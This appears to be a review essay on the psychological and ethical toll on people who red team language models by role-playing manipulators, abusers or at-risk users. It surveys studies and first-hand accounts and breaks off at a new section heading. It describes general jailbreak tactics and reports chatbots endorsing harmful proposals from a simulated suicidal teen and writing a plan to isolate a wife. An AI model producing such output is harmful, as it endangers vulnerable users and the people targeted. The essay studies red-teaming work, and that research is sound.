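# Psychological and ethical costs to human red teamers who role-play manipulation

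## What the work involves and how it could cause harm

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by acting as an adversary or an at-risk user, to find harmful behaviour before other people do. A human tester usually types messages to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and tries to make it produce what its developer wants it to refuse, such as racist abuse, a plan for stalking someone, or encouragement for a teenager who is thinking about suicide. The tester writes up whatever works, and the developer tries to fix it.

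Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, trace the term "red teaming" to US military war games in which some of a force's own members played the enemy, whose colour during the Cold War was red. In computer security, the term came to mean breaking into systems with the owner's permission. Breaking into a network takes technical skill, but getting a chatbot to misbehave mostly takes language, including con artists' methods such as flattery, threats and acting a part. A good tester may therefore spend hours talking like a manipulator.

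Software now does much of the testing. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, only 38 of which relied on people. Because the review counted publications rather than working hours, it is weak evidence of how many people do this for a living. The work called red teaming also varied widely. Engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, testers ranged from laypeople to licensed professionals, and incentives included a fixed fee, prize money and an appeal to help make AI safe. Findings about one group of red teamers may therefore not apply to another.

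A tester's work can involve three kinds of experience. *Exposure* is reading, seeing or hearing disturbing material. *Elicitation* is deliberately causing a model or a person to produce disturbing or forbidden material. *Enactment* is speaking and behaving as a manipulator, abuser or victim to do a task. A red teamer can experience all three within a minute, whereas a content moderator, who reviews what users post on a social platform, normally experiences only exposure.

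### The parts a tester plays

In the simplest case, the tester manipulates the model itself by flattering it, threatening it or pressing it repeatedly. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, quote one red teamer who called this "a strategic dance with the AI". No human is on the receiving end, and the tester may not need to play much of a character.

Posing as a malicious user is different because the tester asks the model to help harm someone else. Gillespie and colleagues list online harassers, sex traffickers, racists and terrorists among the personas a tester might take on. Someone testing for manipulation might play a swindler who wants help winning the trust of a lonely widower. The widower does not exist, but the tester has to imagine him in some detail because the plan has to suit a particular person.

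A tester can also pose as the person at risk. Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, played three troubled teenagers to ten chatbots that offered therapy or companionship, in conversations of 15 to 30 minutes. One was a depressed 15-year-old girl who had stopped her medication and wanted to "cross over" to join her AI friends. Clark, a psychiatrist, praised the bots for their support and pressed them for a clear answer. They endorsed 19 of the 60 harmful proposals, and three of the ten went along with the girl's wish to cross over. Testers in this role play a blameless character, but the bots' harmful replies are addressed directly to them. Clark notes that the study did not need ethics board review because it involved no human participants. That is correct under the usual rules, but it also means nobody had to ask what the conversations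 were like for Clark.

Red teamers rarely play a manipulative AI against a human, but this is the only form of the work in which the target is a live person. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published rules for the "AI-box" game after playing it twice. One player is a superhuman AI locked in a computer, the other is a gatekeeper determined not to release it, and they talk by text for at least two hours. The rules forbid real bribes and threats but otherwise let the AI player ignore the ordinary ethics of persuasion. Neither player may reveal what happened unless both agree, so without that agreement, a person who has spent two hours trying to overcome someone's will can discuss it only with the target. Yudkowsky calls the results anecdotal.

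Some research involves milder forms of this role-play. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people with an incentive to persuade tried to talk quiz-takers into right or wrong answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than they were. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had a model do all the manipulating in nine studies with 10,101 participants. If that becomes the normal method, few people will need to role-play manipulators.

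### Who does it

Employees, contractors, crowdworkers and volunteers all do this work, but on different terms. Employees have job security, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request. Developers also bring in outside experts, and sometimes offer them prestige or free access instead of money. OpenAI brought in more than 50 for GPT-4. At the DEFCON hacker convention in 2023, over 2,000 volunteers, including novices and children, attacked the leading models.

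The best-documented red teamers are an earlier group of 324 US crowdworkers whom Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited for the AI company Anthropic in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Nearly all came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. About 50 of them carried out roughly 80% of the attacks, so any average over the group mostly describes people who did little of the work. Surveys of how "red teamers" feel could have the same problem.

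Evidence from outside the United States is less complete. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, and more than half had under a year's experience. One outsourced tester said that his company looks for especially aggressive users and has them work as attackers alongside the professionals.

### An hour at the keyboard

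Take an invented tester, Dana, a contractor. This morning's task is to find out whether a chatbot will help a man control his wife.

Dana spends the first 15 minutes reading forums where men trade advice on keeping a partner in line, then accounts by women who got out. This is exposure to real material about real people, and it is easy to forget because it happens before any testing starts. One red teamer in *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a study of people who moderate, label and test content for AI systems, described reading white supremacist blogs to absorb how their writers talk, then bringing that back to the team.

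Next, Dana writes a sentence or two on how the attack will go, as Anthropic's crowdworkers had to do. Dana starts enacting the husband at about this point, because Dana has to decide what he wants and how he excuses it to himself. Dana decides that he is charming and feels wronged.

Dana then starts the conversation, typing as the husband, and the model declines to help and suggests counselling. Still in role, Dana acts hurt, explains the husband's side, thanks the model for listening and asks again. Every message is both enactment and elicitation, because Dana is playing the husband while steering the model towards an answer it should not give. On the fourth message, the model gives a considerate, well-organised plan for cutting a woman off from her friends. Reading the plan is exposure again, but this time to material the model wrote because Dana persuaded it to.

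Next, Dana has to stop playing the husband and rate how bad it would be for the wife if he used the output. Dana then rereads the whole exchange to fill in a report. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual contents: the prompts and outputs, a category, a risk level and notes on how the tester judged the risk. When the report is done, Dana starts on a new persona.

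Some arrangements are much faster. In the Anthropic exercise, workers saw two replies at each turn and had to pick the more harmful one. A conversation usually had four turns or fewer, a task was five conversations, and workers could finish at least two tasks an hour. Someone who kept that pace and used all four turns would read 80 replies in an hour and choose the worse of each pair 40 times. Other jobs are slower than Dana's. Acting was only a small part of the day that one of Ren and colleagues' interviewees described, which consisted of reading up on threats, meetings, test plans, setting up environments, simulated attacks, analysis and a report.

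### What could go wrong, in clinical terms

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a disorder of intrusive memories, avoidance, low mood and heightened alertness after trauma. A diagnosis requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Epocrates' *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2024), a summary of the American psychiatric manual, lists four kinds of exposure that qualify: living through the event, witnessing it in person, learning that it happened to someone close, or repeated or extreme exposure to its details. The standard example of the last is a police officer who keeps hearing about child abuse. Material seen through media counts only if the exposure is part of the job.

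Gillespie and colleagues cite that work clause as a reason to take red teamers' risk seriously, and content moderators have relied on it in lawsuits. But it helps red teamers less than it seems to, because the criterion concerns actual or threatened events, and a story invented by a model describes neither. If the criterion is read literally, a tester could have every other symptom and still not qualify for the diagnosis, while a colleague who had studied real abuse cases to build a persona might qualify. A low count of PTSD diagnoses among red teamers would therefore not show that they are well.

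Secondary traumatic stress refers to trauma-like symptoms that people such as therapists can develop from contact with other people's trauma. It also fits awkwardly when the victims are invented. Burnout doesn't require a victim. The World Health Organization, in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019), defines it as the result of chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed, with exhaustion, cynicism about the job or distance from it, and reduced effectiveness. The organisation does not class it as a medical condition. An overloaded accountant can burn out too, so burnout in a red team is weak evidence that the content is to blame.

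Moral injury is lasting guilt, shame or loss of trust after doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something one believes is wrong. It does not require fear or danger, so it seems the most likely harm to red teamers, who write harmful material in physical safety. Desensitisation is a weakening of emotional response after repeated exposure. It may ease a red teamer's distress but also make them a less reliable judge of how harmful an output is.

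### Why acting might be worse than looking

Pendse and colleagues coin the term "interactional labor" for the cycle of simulating a malicious actor, anticipating harms, documenting them and starting again. They argue that a person who helps to create distressing material runs risks that an observer does not. If so, a red teamer who prompted a model to write a vile paragraph could be affected differently from a moderator who only read it. Several theories could explain the difference. They predict different harms in different people, so in principle researchers could tell them apart.

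One possible harm is moral injury, an idea Pendse and colleagues take from Brett Litz and co-workers, who developed it for war veterans in 2009. An act that violates a deeply held moral belief leaves a person with guilt and shame about who they are. If this applies to red teaming, testers should feel guilt more than fear, and those who think that lying or hateful speech is wrong even in pretence should have the most trouble. Failing to prevent a wrong can also cause moral injury, so a tester's state should also depend on what the employer does with the findings. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees had made fake weather-disaster stories as a test. Managers first liked them as social-media promotion for the product, then became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. Learning that an employer considered using such stories on the public might harm a tester, even if the stories themselves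 are not traumatic.

Self-discrepancy theory, from the psychologist Tory Higgins, attributes distress to the gap between how people see themselves and how they would like to be or think they ought to be. It predicts that being good at red teaming can itself be distressing. Gillespie and colleagues quote one red teamer as saying, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." A tester who believes this will see each success as further evidence against their own character. Zhang and colleagues report something similar from their interviews. By the same theory, testers with no particular wish to be gentle people should not feel this distress.

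Cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger described in the 1950s, is the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. People relieve it by changing the behaviour, changing the belief or finding a justification. A strong reason for the act should therefore reduce the discomfort, and a crowdworker on low pay with a vague brief should feel worse than a well-informed employee doing the same task. The theory also suggests that ready-made prompts could be an easy remedy. Zhang and colleagues interviewed a red teamer who liked using them because it was reassuring not to have come up with them. Ready-made prompts remove most of the enactment but leave the exposure and elicitation, so if they reliably reduce distress, exposure cannot be the only cause. One remark in one interview is weak evidence, but an experiment to test the idea would be easy to run. More worryingly, the theory implies that testers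 can also resolve the dissonance by deciding that the material is not so bad.

Emotional labour is the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for managing one's feelings as part of a paid job. Her original cases included flight attendants. Workers who use surface acting display a feeling they do not have, while those who use deep acting make themselves feel it. Surface acting should leave a tester tired and feeling fake. Deep acting should feel less false at the time but make it harder to know afterwards whether the anger was the tester's own. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) connects the idea to red teamers because they have to simulate harmful content as well as observe it. The idea fits text-based work poorly, because Hochschild's workers had to control their faces in front of customers and nobody sees Dana's face. It should fit work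 with voice models better, since the tester has to *sound* like the husband.

The remaining theory is that self and role blur. Pendse and colleagues cite accounts of actors who began to mistake their characters' thoughts for their own, and Gillespie and colleagues mention a "loss of self" among undercover police. On this view, harm grows with the length and depth of immersion, even without moral discomfort. The symptoms should resemble the part, so that a tester becomes short-tempered from playing a bully or frightened from playing a frightened teenager. Blurring and moral injury differ most clearly in what they predict for testers who play victims, since these testers have done nothing to be ashamed of. Moral injury predicts little trouble for someone doing Clark's kind of work, while blurring predicts as much as for Dana.

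### The veterans and the slaughterhouse workers

Pendse and colleagues first cite studies of war veterans as evidence that performing a harmful act is worse for people than seeing one. Several studies found that US veterans who had killed had more symptoms of PTSD than those who had not, even after the researchers adjusted for demographics and exposure to violence. These studies are relevant because they try to separate the effect of killing from the effect of exposure to violence. Nobody has made a similar comparison for red teamers.

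The slaughterhouse evidence is weaker. Slaughterhouse workers have symptoms of PTSD, intrusive thoughts and higher rates of depression and anxiety, which Pendse and colleagues tie to the workers' part in the killing. They mention no comparable adjustment, though the work is also dangerous, monotonous and often badly paid. One of the two works they cite is a law-journal article arguing for legal reform. They give no effect sizes for either group, so a reader cannot tell how much killing itself adds, even among people who really killed.

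Veterans who feel guilty about killing someone did kill a person, and may have been in mortal danger at the time. Slaughterhouse workers see the animals suffer and die in front of them. The wife in Dana's role-play does not exist. Pendse and colleagues concede that red teamers harm no human being and know they are dealing with a program. They respond by citing a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people showed signs of stress while giving shocks to a character they knew was artificial. But stress during a session is much less serious than lasting injury, and the argument depends on showing that one can lead to the other.

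Soldiers kill under orders, and slaughterhouse workers do a legal job that most of society depends on, yet both still seem to suffer psychological harm. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that red teamers are safe because their work is authorised and useful. But the comparison doesn't show how large any effect on them would be. An effect that is large when people die might be tiny or absent when the only result is that a chatbot misbehaves.

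Sometimes there is also a real victim. The AI-box player has a real opponent, and the forum posts Dana read concern real women. A tester who has lived through an abusive marriage, or who belongs to the group the model is insulting, does not need to imagine a victim.

### Reasons to expect little harm

The opposite prediction, that role-playing manipulation does little harm, deserves equal weight. People enjoy playing villains in games, amateur theatre and crime writing, mostly without ill effects. They feel free to do so because everybody knows it is fiction, and for red teamers the fiction ends when they close the chat window.

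Red teamers also have a purpose. One whom Ren and colleagues interviewed found the work very meaningful because he was not stealing or breaking the law, and another described red teams as security guards for AI. Ganguli and colleagues found that their crowdworkers generally enjoyed the task and felt they were helping to make AI less harmful. In response to Litz's theory, such people might say they have violated no moral belief, because they believe in finding the flaw before a real abuser does and acted on that belief.

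The enjoyment reported in the Anthropic result may have come as much from the working arrangements as from the work itself. The company warned workers about the content, encouraged them to choose topics within their own tolerance, and let them decide after each set of five conversations whether to do another. People who disliked the task could leave, and the few dozen who did most of it were presumably those who liked it. A contractor with an assigned topic and a quota can't choose the topic or stop at will.

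The two sides disagree most directly about skill. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers could think of their talent as playfulness and creativity instead of a moral flaw. If play protects people, the most skilled red teamers should be the happiest, but if Higgins's theory is the better guide, they should be the most ashamed.

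## What red teamers report about themselves

Valen Tagliabue, who red teams language models, felt euphoric during one long manipulation of a model and was crying the next day. Jamie Bartlett reported the episode in the Guardian in April 2026, along with Tagliabue's visit to a mental health coach. The episode partly supports both predictions about skilled testers, because Tagliabue enjoyed the work at the time and suffered afterwards. It doesn't prove that guilt was the reason, since a long, intense session can leave people drained whatever it is about.

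The delay matters because it is easiest to ask people how they feel about a task when they finish it. At the end of that session, the tester would probably have reported feeling happy on a questionnaire.

In a 2008 essay, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky wrote that people had offered him thousands of dollars if he could win the AI-box game by talking them into letting the AI out. He played three more games on those terms, won one and lost two, then stopped because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose. He felt shame after failure, perhaps because a losing player is tempted to try nastier things, whereas Higgins's theory seemed to predict shame after success.

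He had a human opponent and real money at stake, so the comparison with ordinary red teaming is loose. But if red teamers react as he did, a well-defended model could be harder on them than a weak one. Failure is also more common than success. The crowdworkers whom Ganguli and colleagues recruited for Anthropic rated their attacks as successful only about 35% of the time, and models trained on human feedback became harder to break as they got bigger.

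Evan Selinger, a philosopher, and Brenda Leong, a lawyer, described their own red teaming in the Boston Globe in January 2024. Pendse and colleagues open their paper with a passage from the essay, in which the two say they expect to remember a dead face hanging by its hair from someone's fist for far too long. They write that the work takes "a deep emotional toll" and will never be finished. They had been pushing the system towards extremes when they saw the face, but their account is mainly evidence about exposure to disturbing content, since a moderator might write the same thing about a real photograph.

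Red teamers who don't role-play can also feel bad about their work. *Why White Box Redteaming Makes Me Feel Weird*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes automated attacks on small language models. During the attacks, the models produced half-coherent text that included "stop", "please" and "don't want to", and in a later project a bug led to outputs that read like screaming. A friend of the researcher argued that models this small were too simple to be conscious. The researcher thought this was almost certainly correct, but wrote that it still "doesn't feel good to be responsible for making models scream".

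That feeling was fairly mild. It distracted the researcher from work, and they coped by compartmentalising, thinking about the benefits of the research and leaning on other people, which they said was "going fine". The case is useful because it involves elicitation without enactment. Feeling responsible for an output was enough to cause unease, even in someone who had not written the messages and didn't believe that anyone was suffering.

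Readers of the essay disagreed about what to do with such feelings. One called them a "moral illusion", like pity for a lamp left out in the rain, where only the person imagining the lamp's feelings is unhappy. That comparison may be right, but the tester's unhappiness is still real. Another reader suggested telling the model afterwards that it had only been an experiment, since this might be healthier for the tester. A third, who had run similar exercises on people in cybersecurity education, agreed and had noticed that both sides did better when the tester explained everything at the end.

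Pendse and colleagues quote four red teamers from Meta who told the DEFCON hacker convention in 2024 to "be kind to your red teams!" because red teams deal with some of humanity's worst subjects. This complaint is again about the subject matter. Of all these people, only Tagliabue and Yudkowsky describe what it was like to spend hours persuading a person or an AI.

### Nine red teamers in a survey of 67

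Zhang and colleagues put the same questions to a larger group. Between June and August 2023, they surveyed 67 people who moderated, labelled or tested content and interviewed 22. Only nine of the survey respondents did any red teaming, and four of those nine did only red teaming. Among the interviewees, seven did some red teaming and one did it exclusively. Technology companies and their contractors helped distribute the invitation. Everyone in the sample had a job or a contract with an organisation, so the study includes no volunteers or crowdworkers.

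The nine red teamers had less exposure than their colleagues, with a median of 15 hours a week in unbroken stretches of an hour and a half. In the whole sample, 61% reviewed or generated content for 30 to 40 hours a week, and the median stretch was three and a half hours a day. Zhang and colleagues suggest that red teamers had fewer hours because the role was too new to be an established full-time profession. The study therefore provides little evidence about the conditions of people who now red team full time.

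Respondents rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5 on average, between "fair" and "good". Nightmares and intrusive thoughts scored 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale, which Zhang and colleagues describe as rare. People with more exposure slept worse, with a correlation of 0.36 for weekly hours and 0.43 for unbroken hours (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in sleep associated with hours, about 13% and 18%. That is enough to take seriously, but most of the variation was unrelated to how long people worked.

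The published sleep scores are for the whole sample, so they can't be used to test whether acting is worse than looking. With separate scores for red teamers, we would expect them to have slept better than everyone else if only the hours count, and worse than their short hours would predict if acting does extra damage. Even then, nine people would have been too few to settle the question.

Everyone in the survey reported having access to professional support such as therapy. Of the 58 people who did no red teaming, 43 used it, compared with five of the nine red teamers. The red team group is so small that if two more of its members had used support, its rate would have been the higher one.

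Interviewees gave some reasons for staying away. One did not feel affected enough to go. Another said that well-being sessions were "not for vendors" (people who work for an outside contractor), which seems to conflict with the survey's finding that everyone had access. A third, who did red teaming only occasionally, was content with walks and the video game Tetris, which researchers have tried as a way to stop disturbing images from staying in people's minds, but said that anyone who did such work for six and a half hours a day should perhaps be forced to play. A colleague who had tried group therapy valued it for showing that other people were having the same experiences.

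Zhang and colleagues report that the better people were at red teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves for making a model produce harmful output. This is the finding most directly relevant to role-play, and it would support Higgins's theory if it held up. However, they give it one sentence, say only that people "could" feel this way, and provide no count or quotation. At most 16 survey respondents and interviewees had the experience to report this, and the real number is probably lower because some interviewees had also filled in the survey.

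The evidence for moral injury is similarly thin. Zhang and colleagues state that moral injury came from adversarial red teaming as well as from viewing content, but their example is the red teamer who read white supremacist blogs, which is a case of viewing content. The quoted words describe that task and don't mention guilt or shame.

In two later workshops, Zhang and colleagues asked 14 workers whether eleven problems the team had identified were real. Psychological and physical symptoms were among the six that participants recognised most readily, and moral injury was among the three they recognised least. This is only weak evidence against the theory that acting causes guilt, because just one of the 14 was an AI tester, and that person was a volunteer. Most of the others moderated, designed or labelled content and had not carried out attacks themselves.

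### How a mixed sample became "red teamers"

The study's most alarming details come from survey respondents identified only by number. One could no longer watch programmes or listen to podcasts that involved child endangerment or gore. Another felt less empathy, two kept going over past decisions with guilt outside working hours, and one described the job as scarring their brain for money. Zhang and colleagues do not give these five people's roles. If the five were drawn at random from the 67 respondents, there would be a 47% chance that none of them had ever done red teaming.

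Pendse and colleagues nevertheless cite Zhang and colleagues' study, together with Selinger and Leong's essay, for the claim that red teamers report moral injury, persistent guilt, impaired sleep, nightmares, intrusive thoughts, hypervigilance and symptoms of PTSD. Jina Suh is an author of both the Pendse and Zhang papers, so this is more likely to be loose wording than ignorance of the data. But the wording changes the meaning a lot, because the study found that nightmares were rare and sleep was fair to good, and 87% of its survey sample did no red teaming. Zhang and colleagues asked about sleep, nightmares and flashbacks because these often go with PTSD, but they did not assess anyone for the disorder.

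The study supports a narrower claim, that some content workers had these symptoms and some red teamers felt bad about making models misbehave. The two groups may well overlap, but the published answers do not show that they do.

Pendse and colleagues make a similar error, but this one weakens their own argument. They write that Anthropic measured its red teamers' well-being and that those red teamers felt positively about their tasks. The well-being figures Anthropic published describe different people.

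### Anthropic's survey of its reviewers

After the attacks, Ganguli and colleagues hired freelancers through Upwork to read a sample of 1,000 conversations and judge how well each attack worked. These reviewers received the well-being survey, which asked how much the tasks they had just completed made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). Fifteen people submitted 49 responses.

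Red teamers reported little negative feeling. "Upset" averaged 0.31, "hostile" 0.16, and "ashamed", "nervous" and "afraid" 0.24 each. Positive feelings were stronger but still below the scale's midpoint of 2: "attentive" averaged 1.73, "active" 1.33, "alert" 1.02, "determined" 0.98 and "inspired" 0.92. The scores suggest that they were paying attention and were not much bothered. The written comments were much warmer, and one reviewer called the tasks "so fun".

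In a group this small, an average can hide how severe and how widespread a feeling was. Forty-six answers of 0 and three of 4 would give an average of 0.24 for "ashamed", and so would thirty-seven answers of 0 and twelve of 1. The first pattern could come from one reviewer who was deeply ashamed on three occasions, and the second from a group in which shame was mild and passing. An employer would need to respond very differently to these two cases.

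The survey was optional and the researchers sent it out by hand, so replies were sporadic. Because they used the same chat channel to hand out work, a freelancer who wanted more tasks had some reason to sound cheerful. The questions were also about the tasks just completed, so they could have missed a reaction like Tagliabue's.

Anthropic focused on reviewers because it thought they might have the riskier job. Attackers chose their own topics, but reviewers had to read harmful conversations that other people had written. Anthropic kept this work to a small group that it knew better, paid them at least $20 an hour instead of by the task, and let them preview and skip conversations. Under Pendse and colleagues' theory, the attackers had the riskier job, because only they helped to create the material.

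Comparable scores from both groups would have been the best evidence so far on that disagreement, but Ganguli and colleagues give no numbers for the attackers, reporting only that they generally enjoyed the work and had no significant negative emotions. It is also unclear how much the attackers acted. Those on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some of them reused one formula repeatedly, changing only a word or two. Someone working that way doesn't have to imagine being another person, so their enjoyment is little evidence of how a tester feels who plays an abusive husband all morning.

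### Testers in China

The people Ren and colleagues interviewed in China had much less support. The interviewers asked about emotional reactions to harmful output and about what employers did to protect mental health. Most companies offered no formal psychological help, and people relied on colleagues or kept quiet. One outsourced tester said his company might give some guidance in meetings, but that staff were responsible for their own mental health.

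One red teamer also felt guilty about "contributing to the mental harm" of the rest of the team while everyone tried to stay strong. This may be the clearest case of something like moral injury in any of the interviews, because colleagues are real people, unlike the imaginary victims in a role-play. A content worker in Zhang and colleagues' study had a related worry about family, and compared talking about the job at home to second-hand smoke.

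One company in the Chinese study was building an AI system for psychological therapy. If a user testing it showed signs of distress, the team contacted them, offered support and arranged a counsellor. An engineer there called this a duty, because the users were helping the company. The same reasoning should cover red teamers, who also help companies test their systems.

The interviews also show how managers can shift harmful work to people who will put up with it. At one e-commerce company, the team that checked AI-generated pornography was mostly male at first. Some men who were uncomfortable with the work moved to other tasks or left. One who resigned told a female colleague that it had affected his sex life, and a manager said it could damage men's physical health. Women gradually took over the task, and managers regarded them as more "stable" and less likely to quit. Only two of the 17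 interviewees were women, and one of them gave this account. She described the effect on the men in some detail, but Ren and colleagues quote nothing from her about the effect on the women.

People staying in a job is weak evidence that it is harmless. A manager looking at that team would have seen complaints fall as women replaced men, and might have concluded that the problem was gone.

Much of the pressure came from inside the companies. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, because this would save trouble later. In a government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers defending. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. It must be demoralising to look for faults for people who would rather not hear about them, but an auditor or a building inspector could have the same experience.

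Ren and colleagues conclude that red teaming generative AI carries more severe psychological risks than red teaming ordinary software. They may be right, but they had no comparison group of ordinary software testers. The distress described in their quotations comes from repetitive labelling, pornographic images, worry about colleagues and pressure from bosses. None of it clearly comes from playing a role. One interviewee, a university researcher, compared labelling to sitting through a psychology experiment for an hour or two, which suggests that tedium was a large part of the problem.

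### Overwork and dread

Long hours and worry about AI can make red teamers ill even without role-play. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that several employees of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models, had gone on leave because of mental strain. *Are We Making a Monster?* (Lee Won-ji, 2026), a summary of that report for a Korean newspaper, describes anxiety and exhaustion among people who study AI's potential dangers to society.

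This is a different problem from Tagliabue's. People who believe a technology may do terrible damage can lie awake over it whether they spend the day pretending to be a terrorist, writing evaluation software or drafting policy. Successful tests could make the dread worse, because each one is more evidence that the danger is real. Skill and distress would then be linked, much as Zhang and colleagues describe, but through fear instead of shame.

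Overwork is easier to spot. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees said their red team was "always overbooked" because the company was releasing so many features. Another expected the workload to rise significantly, did not know how to keep up, and said everyone else on the job was nervous too. A red teamer also complained that people notice the work only when something goes wrong. These complaints are common in many jobs, and they match the World Health Organization's description of burnout better than they match any theory about role-play.

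One way to separate the causes is to ask what would relieve each complaint. Hiring more testers would help an overbooked team, but not a tester who feels ashamed after playing a convincing bully for an hour. Switching that tester to ready-made prompts might ease the shame, but not the fear that the next model will be dangerous. None of the studies asked people to sort their distress this way, so a tester who slept badly could have had any or all of these problems.

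### How common the harm is

Self-reports are good evidence that red teaming upsets some people, whatever is true of other testers. Tagliabue cried, and Selinger and Leong were left with a lasting memory. Self-reports are also the only way to learn what the experience is like for the red teamer. An outsider would not have guessed that Yudkowsky minded losing more than winning, or that a red teamer would feel guilty about colleagues.

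People are less reliable about what caused their feelings. Someone who has read that red teaming causes moral injury may blame a bad month on playing an abusive persona when the cause was overwork. Someone who has grown used to the material may accurately report feeling fine, yet have changed in ways a partner would notice. The red teamer who did not feel affected enough for therapy may not have needed it, or may have misjudged the need.

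The accounts are even less informative about how often harm occurs. Zhang and colleagues' nine red teamers were recruited through companies and personal referrals, so they were not a random sample of everyone in the job. Even if they had been, five out of nine using support would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 86%, and a symptom that none of the nine had could still affect as many as 28% of red teamers.

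It is unclear whether these accounts overstate or understate the harm. Zhang and colleagues warn that their sample may favour people who have stayed in content work, which would make the job look safer than it is. Pendse and colleagues note that employers encourage or require red teamers to keep the flaws they find confidential, so many people with bad experiences may be unable to describe them. However, newspapers and forums attract people with something to tell, and testers who are untroubled by the work have little reason to write about it.

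A usable estimate would need a list of everyone who started the work, including those who left, and questions asked both at the end of a session and some days later. Anthropic's 324 attackers in 2022 were a large enough group for this, but the company's only published scores came from 15 reviewers.

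## Experiments on people who act out harm

For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Sieun Kim and colleagues asked 20 South Koreans to spend 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to insult people like themselves. All 20 were students or graduates of universities outside the Seoul area. Koreans call these universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory word, and often assume that their students and graduates are less able, which affects hiring and dating. The participants made 82 attempts in total and judged 52 successful.

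They filled in the same questionnaires just before and just after the task, which is what the surveys of working red teamers lacked.

| Scale | What people rated | After the task | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | How distressed they felt at that moment, from 0 to 100 | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative affect | How strongly they felt various unpleasant emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Stigma consciousness | How far they expect others to judge them by their university | Rose | 0.71 |
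| Collective self-esteem | How they value their group and think others value it | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | How they value themselves | No significant change | 0.27 |
| Positive affect | How strongly they felt various pleasant emotions | No significant change | 0.08 |

The effect size, Cohen's d, is the average change divided by how much the change varied from person to person. If the changes in distress followed a bell curve, a d of 1.08 would mean that about 86% of people became more distressed. But even small increases can produce a large d. If everyone's distress had risen by between three and five points out of 100, d would have been far larger than 1.08.

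With only 20 participants, an effect size had to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant. The drop in collective self-esteem barely met that threshold, while the drop in individual self-esteem, at 0.27, was too small to distinguish from chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that participants may have protected their view of themselves while losing confidence in their group's standing, but the difference between the two effects is weak evidence for this explanation. The evidence that distress and negative affect rose is much stronger.

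Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and stopped contesting what the chatbot said about people like her. Others felt hurt and tense, drained, or ashamed. Yet 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short. The five may all have been among the six who did not say this, but participants could also be hurt by the task and enjoy it. One of the five said that the chatbot's replies made her sad about her life and that she was proud of a complete attack. Another participant said, "I succeeded in the attack too well that it actually made me angry."

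Reactions to failed attacks were no easier to predict. Many participants were relieved as well as frustrated when a chatbot refused to insult them. But a man whose attacks all failed felt ashamed, because he had kept drawing on his own life to get the chatbot to call him inferior. Before the study he had given the stereotype the lowest possible rating for discomfort, and he ended up among the five. A woman who had given the same rating later said that when the AI speaks, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Asking people in advance how sensitive they are apparently doesn't reliably show who will be upset.

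Kim and colleagues suggest that success at the task may conflict with well-being, but the correlations they report are with frustration and effort. People who found the task more frustrating had larger rises in negative affect (a correlation of 0.54), and those who felt they had tried harder tended to lose more self-esteem. They report no correlation between the number of successful attacks and distress, so the study doesn't settle whether skilled testers feel worse. If anything, the results fit Yudkowsky's dislike of losing, but 20 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

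### Why the distress is hard to interpret

The study had no control group. Forty-five minutes of any difficult, frustrating task might put people in a worse mood, and participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10. Thinking about a stereotype for that long could also raise stigma consciousness without any chatbot. The recruitment notice had warned of offensive content, so some people may have reported distress partly because they expected to feel it.

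Participants both caused and read insults, and they sometimes wrote as people who look down on regional universities. One felt guilty about the pretending itself because she had passed off other people's experiences as her own and written things that conflicted with her values. This is the study's clearest report of guilt from playing a role, though she described the guilt as slight.

The insults were also about the participants themselves, whereas Dana, the invented tester who plays a controlling husband, is not the person being controlled. To separate these effects, the researchers could have asked a second group to read the finished conversations and a third to attack a stereotype about somebody else.

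Some features of the study probably made the effects smaller than they would be at work. The researchers turned away seven applicants who showed signs of heightened alertness after past trauma. People trained in counselling watched for distress, and participants could stop at any time on full pay, which one did ten minutes before the end. Employees with a quota may have none of these protections. On the other hand, the researchers chose people with a personal connection to the material, which most testers given a random topic would not have.

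Participants completed the second set of questionnaires straight after the task, before a breathing exercise and an interview in which they could talk it over, so the scores may reflect how they felt at their worst moment. Nobody took up the offer of direct contact with a mental health professional for sustained distress, which is mildly reassuring. But the researchers did not repeat the questionnaires later, so the results don't show whether a bad mood lasted a few hours or a month.

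### Hurting someone who isn't there

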